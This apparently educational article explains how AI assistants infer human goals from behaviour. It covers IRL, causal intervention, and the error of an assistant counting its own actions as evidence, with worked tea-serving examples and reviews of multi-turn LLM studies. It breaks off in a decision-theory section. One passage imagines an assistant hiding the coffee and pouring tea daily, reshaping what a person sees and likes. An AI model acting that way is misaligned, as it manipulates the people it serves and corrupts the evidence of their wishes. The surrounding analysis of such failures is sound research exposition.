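# Inferring human goals from observed behaviour when the agent's own actions shape the evidence

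## How does an assistant infer what someone wants, and where do its own actions enter?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists study it. Designers of robots and software assistants depend on it because few people can write down everything they want in a form a machine could follow.

The literature calls the person whose goals an assistant should serve the principal. The assistant is any robot or program that acts for the principal without knowing those goals for certain. Inferring goals is harder for an assistant than for a passive observer, because the assistant acts while it learns. It might pour drinks, open doors or suggest files, and the behaviour it learns from is partly a reaction to these actions. If its method of inference ignores this, the assistant can become confident about a goal the principal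 does not have.

### Reading goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets how much each outcome is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour serves. Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). By then, economists had spent more than a decade estimating preferences from sequences of choices, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and find that they have arrived at much the same mathematics. In the largest published application they know of, developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google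 Maps data, and route quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

Behaviour alone rarely shows what someone wants. Someone who walks to the kitchen every morning may want tea, the warmth of the stove, or a table to read at, and each of these fits the walk equally well. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and used rules of thumb to pick one reward function from the many that fit. The ambiguity matters more once an assistant starts to help, because its arrival changes the consequences of the person's actions. Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour when actions have different consequences.

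In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up the search for a single answer and assigned a probability to every candidate. Let θ, the goal parameter, stand for the unknown quantity that fixes what the person wants. The assistant starts with a prior probability P(θ) for each possible value. It also needs a likelihood model, which is an assumption about how probable each action a is for a person with each goal, written P(a | θ). When the person acts, Bayes' rule combines the two:

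P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

The numerator multiplies the goal's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action given that goal. The denominator sums this product over all the goals, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the update, so an action that is equally probable under every goal leaves the prior unchanged.

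Most of the weight therefore rests on the likelihood model. A model of a perfectly rational person would fail at the first slip, since one mistaken action would have probability zero under the true goal and would rule it out for good. The usual remedy is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model:

P(a | θ) is proportional to exp(β × value of a under θ)

"Value" here covers everything the person can expect to gain from the action onwards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and the actions carry no information. As β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback too, where developers fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of model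 outputs.

Economists interpret the same formula differently. They assume the person always takes the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything the person weighs. Under both interpretations, the observer can infer only differences in value from behaviour, because the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals β times the gap between their values. The observer also cannot separate β from the size of that gap. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a person who is noisier than the model assumes behaves exactly like a person with the assumed β whose rewards are all proportionally smaller.

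### Tea or coffee

Suppose a person comes into the kitchen wanting either tea or coffee, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee. If the assistant does nothing, someone who wants tea reaches for the tea tin with probability 0.9, and someone who wants coffee does so with probability 0.2 (perhaps the coffee has run low). The person reaches for the tin. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of that reach gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for tea and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for coffee, so the probability of tea rises to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87.

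Suppose the assistant has already put a cup of tea on the table. Someone who wants tea drinks it with probability 0.95, and someone who wants coffee drinks it with probability 0.6, because it is there and hot. If the person drinks, the probability that they want tea rises only to 0.57/0.81, or 0.70.

| What the assistant did | What the person does | Probability for a tea-wanter | Probability for a coffee-wanter | Belief in tea afterwards |
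|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reaches for the tea tin | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Nothing | Does not reach for it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Served tea | Drinks it | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Served tea | Leaves it | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

If an assistant used the unassisted likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.2, for the person with a cup already on the table, it would arrive at 0.87 instead of 0.70, even though its prior and arithmetic were sound. The error compounds with repeated observations. If the person drinks the served tea three mornings in a row, and each morning counts as separate evidence, the correct probability that they want tea is 0.86, but the assistant would arrive at 0.99. Someone who wanted coffee would still drink all three cups about one time in five.

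The noisily rational model explains the difference. With β at 1, a coffee-wanter who is left alone passes over the tin by odds of 4 to 1, a value gap of 1.4 against it. With a cup ready, the same person drinks it by odds of 3 to 2, a gap of 0.4 in favour. The person's taste is the same, but getting coffee now means leaving a hot drink and making another. The choice of β also matters, because the two candidate goals have fixed values and rescaling the reward cannot compensate for a wrong β. If an assistant kept the unassisted gaps but took the person to be twice as reliable (β = 2), then on seeing the person reach for the tin it would put the probability that they want what is in it at 0.96.

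If a person leaves the served tea, the assistant's belief that they want tea falls to 0.16, just as it does if they ignore the tin. But the assistant sees served tea refused only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the ignored tin, so pouring first halves its chance of finding out that it was wrong.

A designer could handle the cup by including it in the description of the situation and giving each case its own likelihoods. A person who adapts to the assistant is harder to model. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person follows a stationary policy, a rule for choosing actions that stays the same over time whatever has happened before. Someone who stops reaching for the tin because they have learned that tea arrives at eight breaks that assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews earlier methods for imperfect or uncertain people, all of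 which also treat the person's policy as fixed.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) measures how wrongly assuming that a demonstrator's policy is fixed can affect inference. In its simulations, a demonstrator was still learning its way around a five-by-five grid while an observer tried to identify its reward function from 25 candidates, each with an initial probability of 4 per cent. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that assumed a fixed policy still gave the true candidate barely more than 4 per cent. Observers that allowed for learning but got its details somewhat wrong gave it 20 per cent or more in many cases. The demonstrators were programs that changed through practice, not in response to help, so the figures do not carry over to assisted people. They suggest, however, that allowing for change matters more than modelling it precisely.

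### Conditioning, intervention and confounders

In the second half of the example, the assistant's belief that the person wanted tea stayed at 0.6 while the assistant poured, and changed only when the person drank. The justification for this is causal and does not follow from the rules of probability.

A diagram of the situation has three points: what the person wants, which drink arrives, and how the person responds. An arrow runs from the drink to the response because people respond to what they are served. Another runs from the want to the response because someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee will respond differently to the same cup. Whether a third arrow runs from the want to the drink depends on who is serving.

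If an old friend who knows the person's tastes is serving, there is a third arrow, from what the person wants to what the friend pours. An onlooker who sees the friend pour tea can conclude that the person probably wants tea. This kind of update, which treats a fact as merely observed, is called conditioning. Here, what the person wants is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action (the pouring) and its outcome (the drinking). Tea looks more popular than it is because the friend pours it mostly for people who like it.

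If the assistant is serving and does not know what the person wants, the third arrow is missing. Its pouring is an intervention, written do(a): an action set from outside, which therefore carries no information about the causes that would normally produce it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines the operation on a model of causes and effects. One deletes the equation that usually determines the variable, puts a constant in its place and leaves the other equations alone. The change then travels forward along the arrows and never back, so

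P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) derives this result on a graph of the same shape and concludes that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. After the assistant takes action a and observes response o, its belief in each goal θ is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a). Conditioning on the action as well would add the factor P(a | θ), which describes how a server who knew the goal would have chosen and does not belong in the assistant's calculation.

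We cannot tell which graph is right from data on drinks served and drinks finished alone, however much we collect. Pearl insists that confounding is a causal notion that statistical methods alone can't detect or correct, and that the real assumptions in such a graph lie in the arrows left out. To decide between the graphs, someone has to know how the server chose what to serve. The designer of an assistant is better placed to know how it chooses than most scientists, who have to guess what guided the people they study.

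### Where the formal problem came from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models the problem as a "hidden-goal" decision process. The person has a goal from a known list and takes turns acting with the assistant, which can see everything except the goal. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal after each of the person's actions, but not after its own, as the causal argument requires.

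In one test, graduate students moved through a grid where they had to open a door before every move, while an assistant tried to open the right door for them. The assistant cut their actions by just over half. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78 per cent. So a simple method can do well when wrong guesses make no extra work for the person and the goal does not change.

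As their initial likelihood model, Fern and colleagues used the noisily rational model with values computed as if the assistant did not exist. The calculation included past help, because a door that was already open counted as part of the situation, but it left out any help the person might be expecting. A student who waited for the assistant to open a door would therefore have looked irrational. The system could correct its model of each student from experience. Some students kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible.

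*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second decision-maker, whereas Fern and colleagues had treated the person as part of the environment. It addresses two flaws in plain IRL. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, so it should pursue the person's reward instead. The second flaw is more fundamental. IRL assumes that people act as if they were alone, but someone who knows that a robot is learning may slow down, explain or demonstrate. The paper's solution is the assistance game, in which person and assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. Early versions had about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with roughly 10^400.

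### Five routes into the evidence

The assistant's conduct can enter the evidence in several ways, and the kitchen graph helps to keep them apart.

- The assistant can misread its own action as evidence. It pours tea and then counts the tea as a sign of what the person wants, as though the friend had poured it. Its model contains an arrow from the want to the drink, and the kitchen does not. This error is self-delusion.

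- Its action can change what the person does while the goal stays the same, as the waiting cup did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what an assistant should conclude from one action depends on the person's entire policy, because that policy fixes the likelihoods.

- It can select which evidence appears. An assistant that pours tea every morning never sees which tin the person would have chosen. Selection can also help. Fern and colleagues mention asking a question as an action with no purpose except information, and Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to a constant. Varying the help may therefore teach an assistant more than repeating it.

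- It can change the goal. A month of good tea may convert a coffee drinker, which adds an arrow from the drink to the want. Fern and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues both exclude this by assuming a fixed goal. With such an arrow in place the rule P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) no longer holds, and the assistant should revise its belief as soon as it acts.

- It can change what the person sees. Suppose the assistant moves the coffee to a high cupboard. A coffee-wanter who finds none reaches for the tea tin, and the old probability of 0.2 is now far too low. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied a neighbouring case, in which people act sensibly on false beliefs about what their actions will do. In simulation, standard IRL drew the wrong reward function from such behaviour, while a method that first estimated the beliefs could recover the right one.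 When twelve people steered a simulated lunar lander, the estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's true physics did.

A single habit of the assistant's can affect the evidence in several of these ways at once. An assistant that puts the coffee out of sight and pours tea every day changes what the person sees and does, and perhaps, in time, what they like. Its records would show a finished cup of tea each morning whichever of the three had changed.

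## What goes wrong when an assistant counts its own action as evidence?

Self-delusion can occur without the person doing anything. An assistant can guess that someone wants tea, pour a cup, and count the pouring as evidence, becoming almost sure of its guess before the person has come into the kitchen. It is easy to build this error in by accident, because even a model that perfectly predicts an expert's behaviour will make it as soon as someone uses the model to act in the expert's place.

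### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model learns from records that list which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model is faultless as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half of holding the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, it infers that the prize is there and always correctly predicts a prize.

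Suppose the model now chooses a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it follows its own prediction and picks a box at random, say box 1. It then adds this choice to its history as it would add the expert's. In every record where someone opened box 1, the prize was in box 1, so the model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would have done the same after picking box 2, although the true probability is one half in either case.

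With θ as the position of the prize and o as what the opened box holds, the mistaken and the correct beliefs are

P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor that drops out is again P(a | θ), which belongs to the expert's informed choice and not to the model's random pick. (Evidential decision theory, which lets agents treat their own choices as evidence, is about choices that do correlate with a hidden fact.)

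In the box problem, the extra factor is 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 0 if it is in box 2, so the model is certain the prize is in box 1 before it sees inside. If box 1 turns out to hold a frog, the model has no possibilities left. The frog rules out a prize in box 1, and the extra factor has already ruled out a prize in box 2, because the imagined expert would never have opened box 1 if the prize were in box 2. Both arrangements then have probability zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

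The action still has to appear in the last factor of the correct formula, P(o | θ, a), because a frog in box 1 means something different from a frog in box 2. The assistant should remember what it did, but it should not infer the goal from its action as if an expert had chosen it.

Most programs that learn by trial and error don't count their own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues explain that the programs' designers treat an action as a setting that determines which outcomes are likely. The action has no probability of its own, so P(a | θ) never enters the calculation. The problem can arise in models that learn actions and outcomes together as one sequence, as language models do. Nervous systems may have faced the same problem. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which can then discount the effects of the body's own movements. Some researchers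 think this is why people can't tickle themselves.

### Tea poured on a guess

Suppose the assistant learned its job by watching a butler who knows what each person wants and serves it 95 per cent of the time. The butler retires and the assistant takes over, but it doesn't know what each person wants. It still assigns a probability of 0.6 to the person wanting tea, and it pours tea.

If the assistant conditions on having poured, it multiplies 0.6 by 0.95 to get 0.57 for tea, and 0.4 by 0.05 to get 0.02 for coffee. Its belief in tea rises to 0.57/0.59, or about 0.97. That belief would stay at 0.60 if the assistant treated the pouring as an intervention.

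The damage grows once the person responds. The chances that a served cup gets drunk are the same as in the earlier example.

| What has happened | Belief in tea, pouring as an intervention | Belief in tea, pouring as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant pours tea | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| The person drinks it | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| The person leaves it | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| The person leaves it three mornings in a row | 0.003 | 0.95 |

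In the last row, the assistant grows more confident that the person wants tea each time they refuse it. A refusal should count against tea by 8 to 1, since someone who wants coffee leaves the cup with probability 0.4 and someone who wants tea leaves it with probability 0.05. But the assistant also counts its own pouring as evidence for tea, at 19 to 1, so each refused serving multiplies the odds on tea by 19/8, or about 2.4.

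This doesn't always happen. If the butler had served the right drink only 70 per cent of the time, pouring a drink would count as evidence that it was the right one at odds of only 7 to 3, and the refusals would outweigh it, though more slowly than they should. The error grows with the expert's accuracy, because an assistant that imitates a more accurate expert treats its own actions as stronger evidence.

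### Certainty with no feedback at all

In a variant without the person's response, the assistant leaves a drink on a tray outside a closed door each morning and never learns what happens to it. The assistant chooses the drink by sampling from its own prediction of what the butler would serve, then updates on that choice as if the butler had made it.

Let b be its current belief in tea. It pours tea with probability

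q = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)

After pouring tea its belief becomes 0.95b/q, and after pouring coffee it becomes 0.05b/(1 − q). The average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is

q × 0.95b/q + (1 − q) × 0.05b/(1 − q) = 0.95b + 0.05b = b

So the belief does not change on average, but it changes a lot in any single run, because each cup of tea multiplies the odds on tea by 19 and each cup of coffee divides them by 19. Starting from a belief of 0.6, the assistant pours tea on the first morning with probability 0.59. If it does, its belief rises to 0.97 and it pours tea the next day with probability 0.92, which would raise its belief to 0.998.

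With steps of that size, the belief has to end up at 0 or 1. Since its average stays at 0.6, it must reach 1 in 60 per cent of runs and 0 in the other 40 per cent. This calculation doesn't depend on what the person wants, so the percentages are the same whether they want tea or coffee. If the starting belief was accurate, the assistant ends up certain and wrong in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of cases. If it hadn't treated its own choices as evidence and had served tea every day, it would have been wrong in 40 per cent.

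This failure is hard to notice because the assistant passes a standard test of sound reasoning. The test requires that the belief someone expects to hold tomorrow, averaged over everything they might learn, equals the belief they hold today. Anyone who expects to be surer tomorrow that a person wants tea should already be surer now. The self-conditioning assistant meets this requirement exactly, but only because it produces the "evidence" itself, at the rates it predicts. Comparing its beliefs with the facts would expose the error, because only 60 per cent of the people it has become certain want tea actually want it.

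### The sequential rule

For an agent that acts many times, Ortega and colleagues give a general rule. It should draw its next action from

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

In the kitchen, the assistant would draw a goal at random according to its current belief, tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with 0.4, and then do whatever the butler would do for a person with that goal. It would then update its belief using only the person's response. This procedure is called Thompson sampling, a common method for choosing among options of unknown value. Its users usually justify it as a rule of thumb for balancing trying things out against sticking with what works. Here it follows from imitating an expert while treating one's own actions as interventions, and under broad conditions it converges on the expert's behaviour. With no feedback, as outside the closed door, the assistant's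 belief stays at 0.6 and it pours tea with probability 0.59 every morning.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two ways of updating in a small simulation. A slot machine has five arms, one of which pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows the best arm but is careless, pulling it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Each kind of imitator was run three times for twenty rounds. The imitator that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, and in one of these it pulled the same arm 19 times although it paid only five times. The imitator that treated its pulls as interventions ended on the best arm in all three. Six short runs are more an illustration than a test, but the arithmetic explains them. A pull that pays nothing should cut the odds that the arm is the best one, relative to any other arm, to a third.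 An imitator that counts the pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, so a losing pull doubles them.

### Training a model to disregard its own choices

A designer who has written down the full model can delete the factor P(a | θ), but a neural network trained on sequences has no such factor. It maps a history to a prediction, and whether it treats its own actions as evidence depends on the histories it was trained on. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of training signal.

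For observations, the training signal is factual. The network predicts what will happen next, and the training procedure penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to what actually happened.

For actions, the training signal is counterfactual. The network predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who can see the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The penalty depends on the probability the network had given to the expert's action. The procedure then discards the expert's action and continues the episode from the network's action.

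This works because the actions in the network's history now come from the network, which couldn't see the hidden fact. Those actions therefore carry no information about the fact, and the best predictor learns not to treat them as evidence about it. An older method called DAgger also asks an expert for corrections in situations the learner has got itself into, but its purpose is to stop the learner drifting into states that the expert's records never covered. A perfect imitator of the expert would hardly need it. When the expert knows something the learner can't see, the learner still needs corrections, however good it becomes and however much data it has.

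Recordings can't replace a live expert. Suppose the butler served coffee on a recorded morning and the network, replaying it, chooses tea. The recording doesn't show how that person would have responded to tea. Splicing in a morning when the butler did serve tea doesn't help, because the butler probably served it to someone who wanted it. Ortega and colleagues stress that more recordings would not solve this, even if they contained every possible sequence of events, and they leave the problem open.

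For some imitators, it doesn't matter which formula they use. If the assistant can already observe the hidden fact, for example because the person has asked for tea, then its own choice of tea adds no information and the two formulas agree. They also agree if nothing hidden guided the expert. A butler who served whichever drink was nearest would have the same P(a | θ) for every goal, so the factor would cancel. When observations nearly reveal the hidden fact, the delusion exists but has little effect.

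### When the hidden fact is who is acting

In 2021 these arguments were mostly theoretical. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, built small models that had the fault, and then fixed it. They begin with an example similar to the prize and the frog. A trader knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A model trained only on the trades and the profits learns that every trade makes money. When it trades by itself, it buys and sells at random and loses half the time, but predicts a profit every time.

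They found a second fault with the same structure, in which the hidden cause is the skill of whoever is acting. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Playing a heart in the first round gives an even chance of winning, whatever the player chooses later. Starting with a diamond and then playing any heart loses.

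Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and a user then asks it for the moves of a winning player. Random players who open with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who open with a heart win half the time. Only a third of the winners opened with a diamond, so the model opens with a heart two times out of three. Yet if the model opened with a diamond, it would certainly win, because every winning record that opens with a diamond continues with diamonds. The model chooses its first move as though a random player were going to make the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It makes a model choose plans that need several good moves in a row less often than it should.

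Both faults come from the records, so retraining the model on its own behaviour removes them, while a larger model or more records of the same kind would not. When the trading model trades at random, its choices have no connection with where the stock is heading, so about half of the new records end in a loss. A model retrained on these records learns the true odds without an expert's explanation. In the card game, each round of retraining on the model's own wins doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, so the probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process ends in the best possible policy if the model initially gives every move some chance.

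They tested each cure on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For self-delusion they used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code never changed, the other five varied from game to game, and the experts in the training records always knew all 15. The trained model flipped the last switches more or less blindly, then predicted that the lock would open. Its predictions were 1.39 away from the true probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. After they retrained the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, the divergence fell to 0.18. Retraining corrected the model's confidence but hardly changed its success rate, which was 17.1 per cent of games, compared with 16.3 per cent before.

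The test of the second fault used noughts and crosses and a Decision Transformer, a model that takes the desired result as part of its input and predicts moves to match. It trained on all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against a random opponent. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half, two rounds of retraining on its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second. But in games where it went first, the direct measure of incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a decline only in the long run, but the better scores are weak evidence that incoherence decreased.

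Correcting this error requires feedback from real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues describe what happens without it: a language model writes a lot of text that ends up on the web, and the next round of training treats that text as if people had written it, which reinforces the model's existing errors. The same would happen to an assistant retrained on a log of the drinks it had served. Also recording which drinks people refused would correct its errors, provided the assistant's earlier help hadn't already changed how people respond.

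### Language models and their own earlier words

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text, so in a conversation its own words and the user's sit in one sequence. The hidden fact is whatever the user knows or wants, and only the user's words are evidence about it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that announces that the menu is cheeseburgers, hears from the customer that it is tacos, agrees, and soon announces cheeseburgers again. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses that the author of a research paper is "Maxwell", writes the name, and then treats it as established.

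According to Ortega and colleagues, the error should be small when users say plainly what they want and large when their messages are ambiguous. It should therefore be large when people reveal a request bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this situation in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, though not as a test of the causal theory. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, arithmetic and other tasks, and cut each into a first piece that gave the general aim and further pieces that added details. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list.

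Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39 per cent lower in conversation than with the original instruction. With the bulleted list, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The models mainly became less consistent. Their best runs got 16 per cent worse, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Translation was an exception. Two models translated a document just as well when it arrived two sentences at a time, since a later sentence rarely changes how an earlier one should be translated.

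Two further results suggest that the models rely on their own guesses. On programming and arithmetic, models averaged 30.9 when they first offered an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. But the models chose when to answer, and the problems they answered early may differ in other ways. The second result is stronger evidence. GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the user ended the conversation by restating the whole request, and 90.9 when it got the same pieces as a list with no conversation before them. It had everything it needed in both cases, so the earlier exchange must have lowered its score by about 14 points.

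That exchange contained both the user's fragments and the model's replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, separated the two by blanking out the replies and keeping the user's messages. On arithmetic problems revealed in pieces, this recovered part of the lost accuracy. They also had a second model search real conversations for errors that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies. The second model flagged 104 of 729 replies. In one example, a user had asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged only to the old one.

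Huang and colleagues tested whether long conversations were confusing the model by replacing its earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generating new answers. All 96 carried-over errors they retested disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared on any second attempt, and a model can't copy a mistake that is no longer there, but the result still makes length alone an unlikely cause. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the nonsense in its "earlier replies", so it could tell which words were supposed to be its own.

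Blanking out the assistant's replies removes more than the theory requires. It removes the mistaken evidence, P(a | θ), but it also removes the action from P(o | θ, a). If a user writes that the second reference doesn't work, the model can't interpret the message without its earlier suggestions. In the real conversations, blanking the replies slightly lowered answer quality by the main measure. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often did better than keeping it in full.

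Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that an early guess is a reasonable attempt to help, and that the trouble starts when the user carries on without objecting and the model takes this for agreement. The model would then be misreading the user's response, which is a different error from counting its own action as evidence. They found the drop in performance in newer models too. GPT-5.2's average score over four tasks fell from about 91 per cent with complete instructions to 48.5 per cent in conversation, and recovered to 72.6 per cent when a second model rewrote the conversation as a single request.

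The details of that remedy fit both explanations. The rewriting model used rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with successful requests. One rule was to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved an answer is not satisfied with it, which addresses the misread silence. Another was to collect the facts the user had supplied and ignore the assistant's responses, which is close to what Ortega and colleagues recommend. Liu and colleagues also argue that training can't close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information, but the scores for the bulleted list show that, in this benchmark, the information is there by the last message.

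Training has closed most of the gap in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught models to wait or ask for details while a request was incomplete. They then had each model go through a conversation, writing its own replies, and trained its final answer to match the one it would give if it saw the whole request at once. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 44.7 per cent to 55.6 after the first stage and to 71.7 after the second, level with its score on the bulleted list. When the second stage used stock replies instead of the model's own, accuracy reached only 60.0.

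This closely resembles counterfactual teaching, because the learner continues from its own actions and the correction comes from a source with information that was hidden from the learner when it acted. Training on the model's own replies may have had a 12-point advantage because the model was learning how little those replies reveal about the user. But the advantage could also arise if, as with DAgger, the model simply needed practice in the situations it creates. The first stage makes the advantage even harder to interpret, since a model that holds back has fewer wrong guesses to be misled by.

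Later tests show that the difficulty persists in newer models but reveal little about its cause. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where users add to their requests, revise them or switch to something else, models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 were up to about 30 per cent less accurate than on single requests. Some of that loss may occur because the models are slow to notice the change. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell only from 74.7 per cent on opening requests to 68.6 per cent on the second follow-up, but the automatic grader lacked access to evidence gathered earlier in the dialogue, so it may have marked down some sound answers.

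Together, the experiments give good evidence that a model's earlier replies lead it into error, but weaker evidence that self-delusion is the reason. A model that patches its old code when it should start again is relying too much on a draft, but it may not have inferred anything about what the user wants. Correct programs in Laban and Hayashi's conversations were 27 per cent longer than those written from complete instructions, which looks more like patching than a mistaken belief. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could present the same wrong guess, word for word, as coming from either the model itself or a colleague who had read the user's full request. A model that correctly accounted for the source of its evidence would give weight to the colleague's guess and none to its own. Giving both equal weight would be self-delusion in the strict sense.

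## Can an agent's own choice ever be good evidence?

If an assistant guesses that a person wants tea and pours it, its own choice tells it nothing new about the person. Other choices can be connected with what an agent wants to know, because the person may have predicted the choice and prepared for it, or because one hidden cause may have shaped both the choice and the fact the agent wants to learn. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about how an agent should treat these connections when deciding what to do. The two main positions are evidential and causal decision theory.

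### Two ways to value an action

Under both theories, an agent should pick the action with the highest expected value, but the theories use different probabilities to calculate it. Let s be a hidden state of the world that the agent can't affect, and u(s, a) the value of taking action a in that state.

Evidential value of a = Σ P(s | a) × u(s, a)

Causal value of a = Σ P(s) × u(s, a)

The evidential formula treats the action as evidence about the state, while the causal formula does not. The causal formula again uses the rule P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), this time for choosing instead of learning. The two formulas give the same value whenever the action provides no evidence about the state.

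They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the million a probability of 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. The evidential values are

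One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box. A causal reasoner takes both, because the choice cannot change whether the million is already there. If p is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. With these sums, the evidential reasoner takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, so the two disagree even if the predictor is barely better than chance. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

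The smoking lesion problem makes the evidential answer look worse. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Because people now know that smoking causes cancer, Everitt and colleagues use a version in which a parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. The agent has an even chance of carrying the parasite. Hosts pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1, and having the parasite is worth −10.

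| | Pet the kitten | Don't pet it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 |
| Causal value | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

The evidential reasoner leaves the kitten alone, which spares the reasoner some bad news but doesn't improve the reasoner's health. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how well its followers do. By that standard, each theory fails in one of the two problems, because people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer and people who pet the kitten end up happier. The correlation in Newcomb's problem exists because someone studied how the agent decides and acted on what they found, whereas in the kitten problem the hidden state influences the agent's behaviour directly.

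### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a thoughtful evidential reasoner would pet the kitten after all. If an agent is rational, the parasite can affect what it does only by changing its beliefs and desires, for example by giving it an urge to stroke cats. The agent can notice this urge, the "tickle", before it acts. Once it knows about the urge t, the action adds no further news about the parasite:

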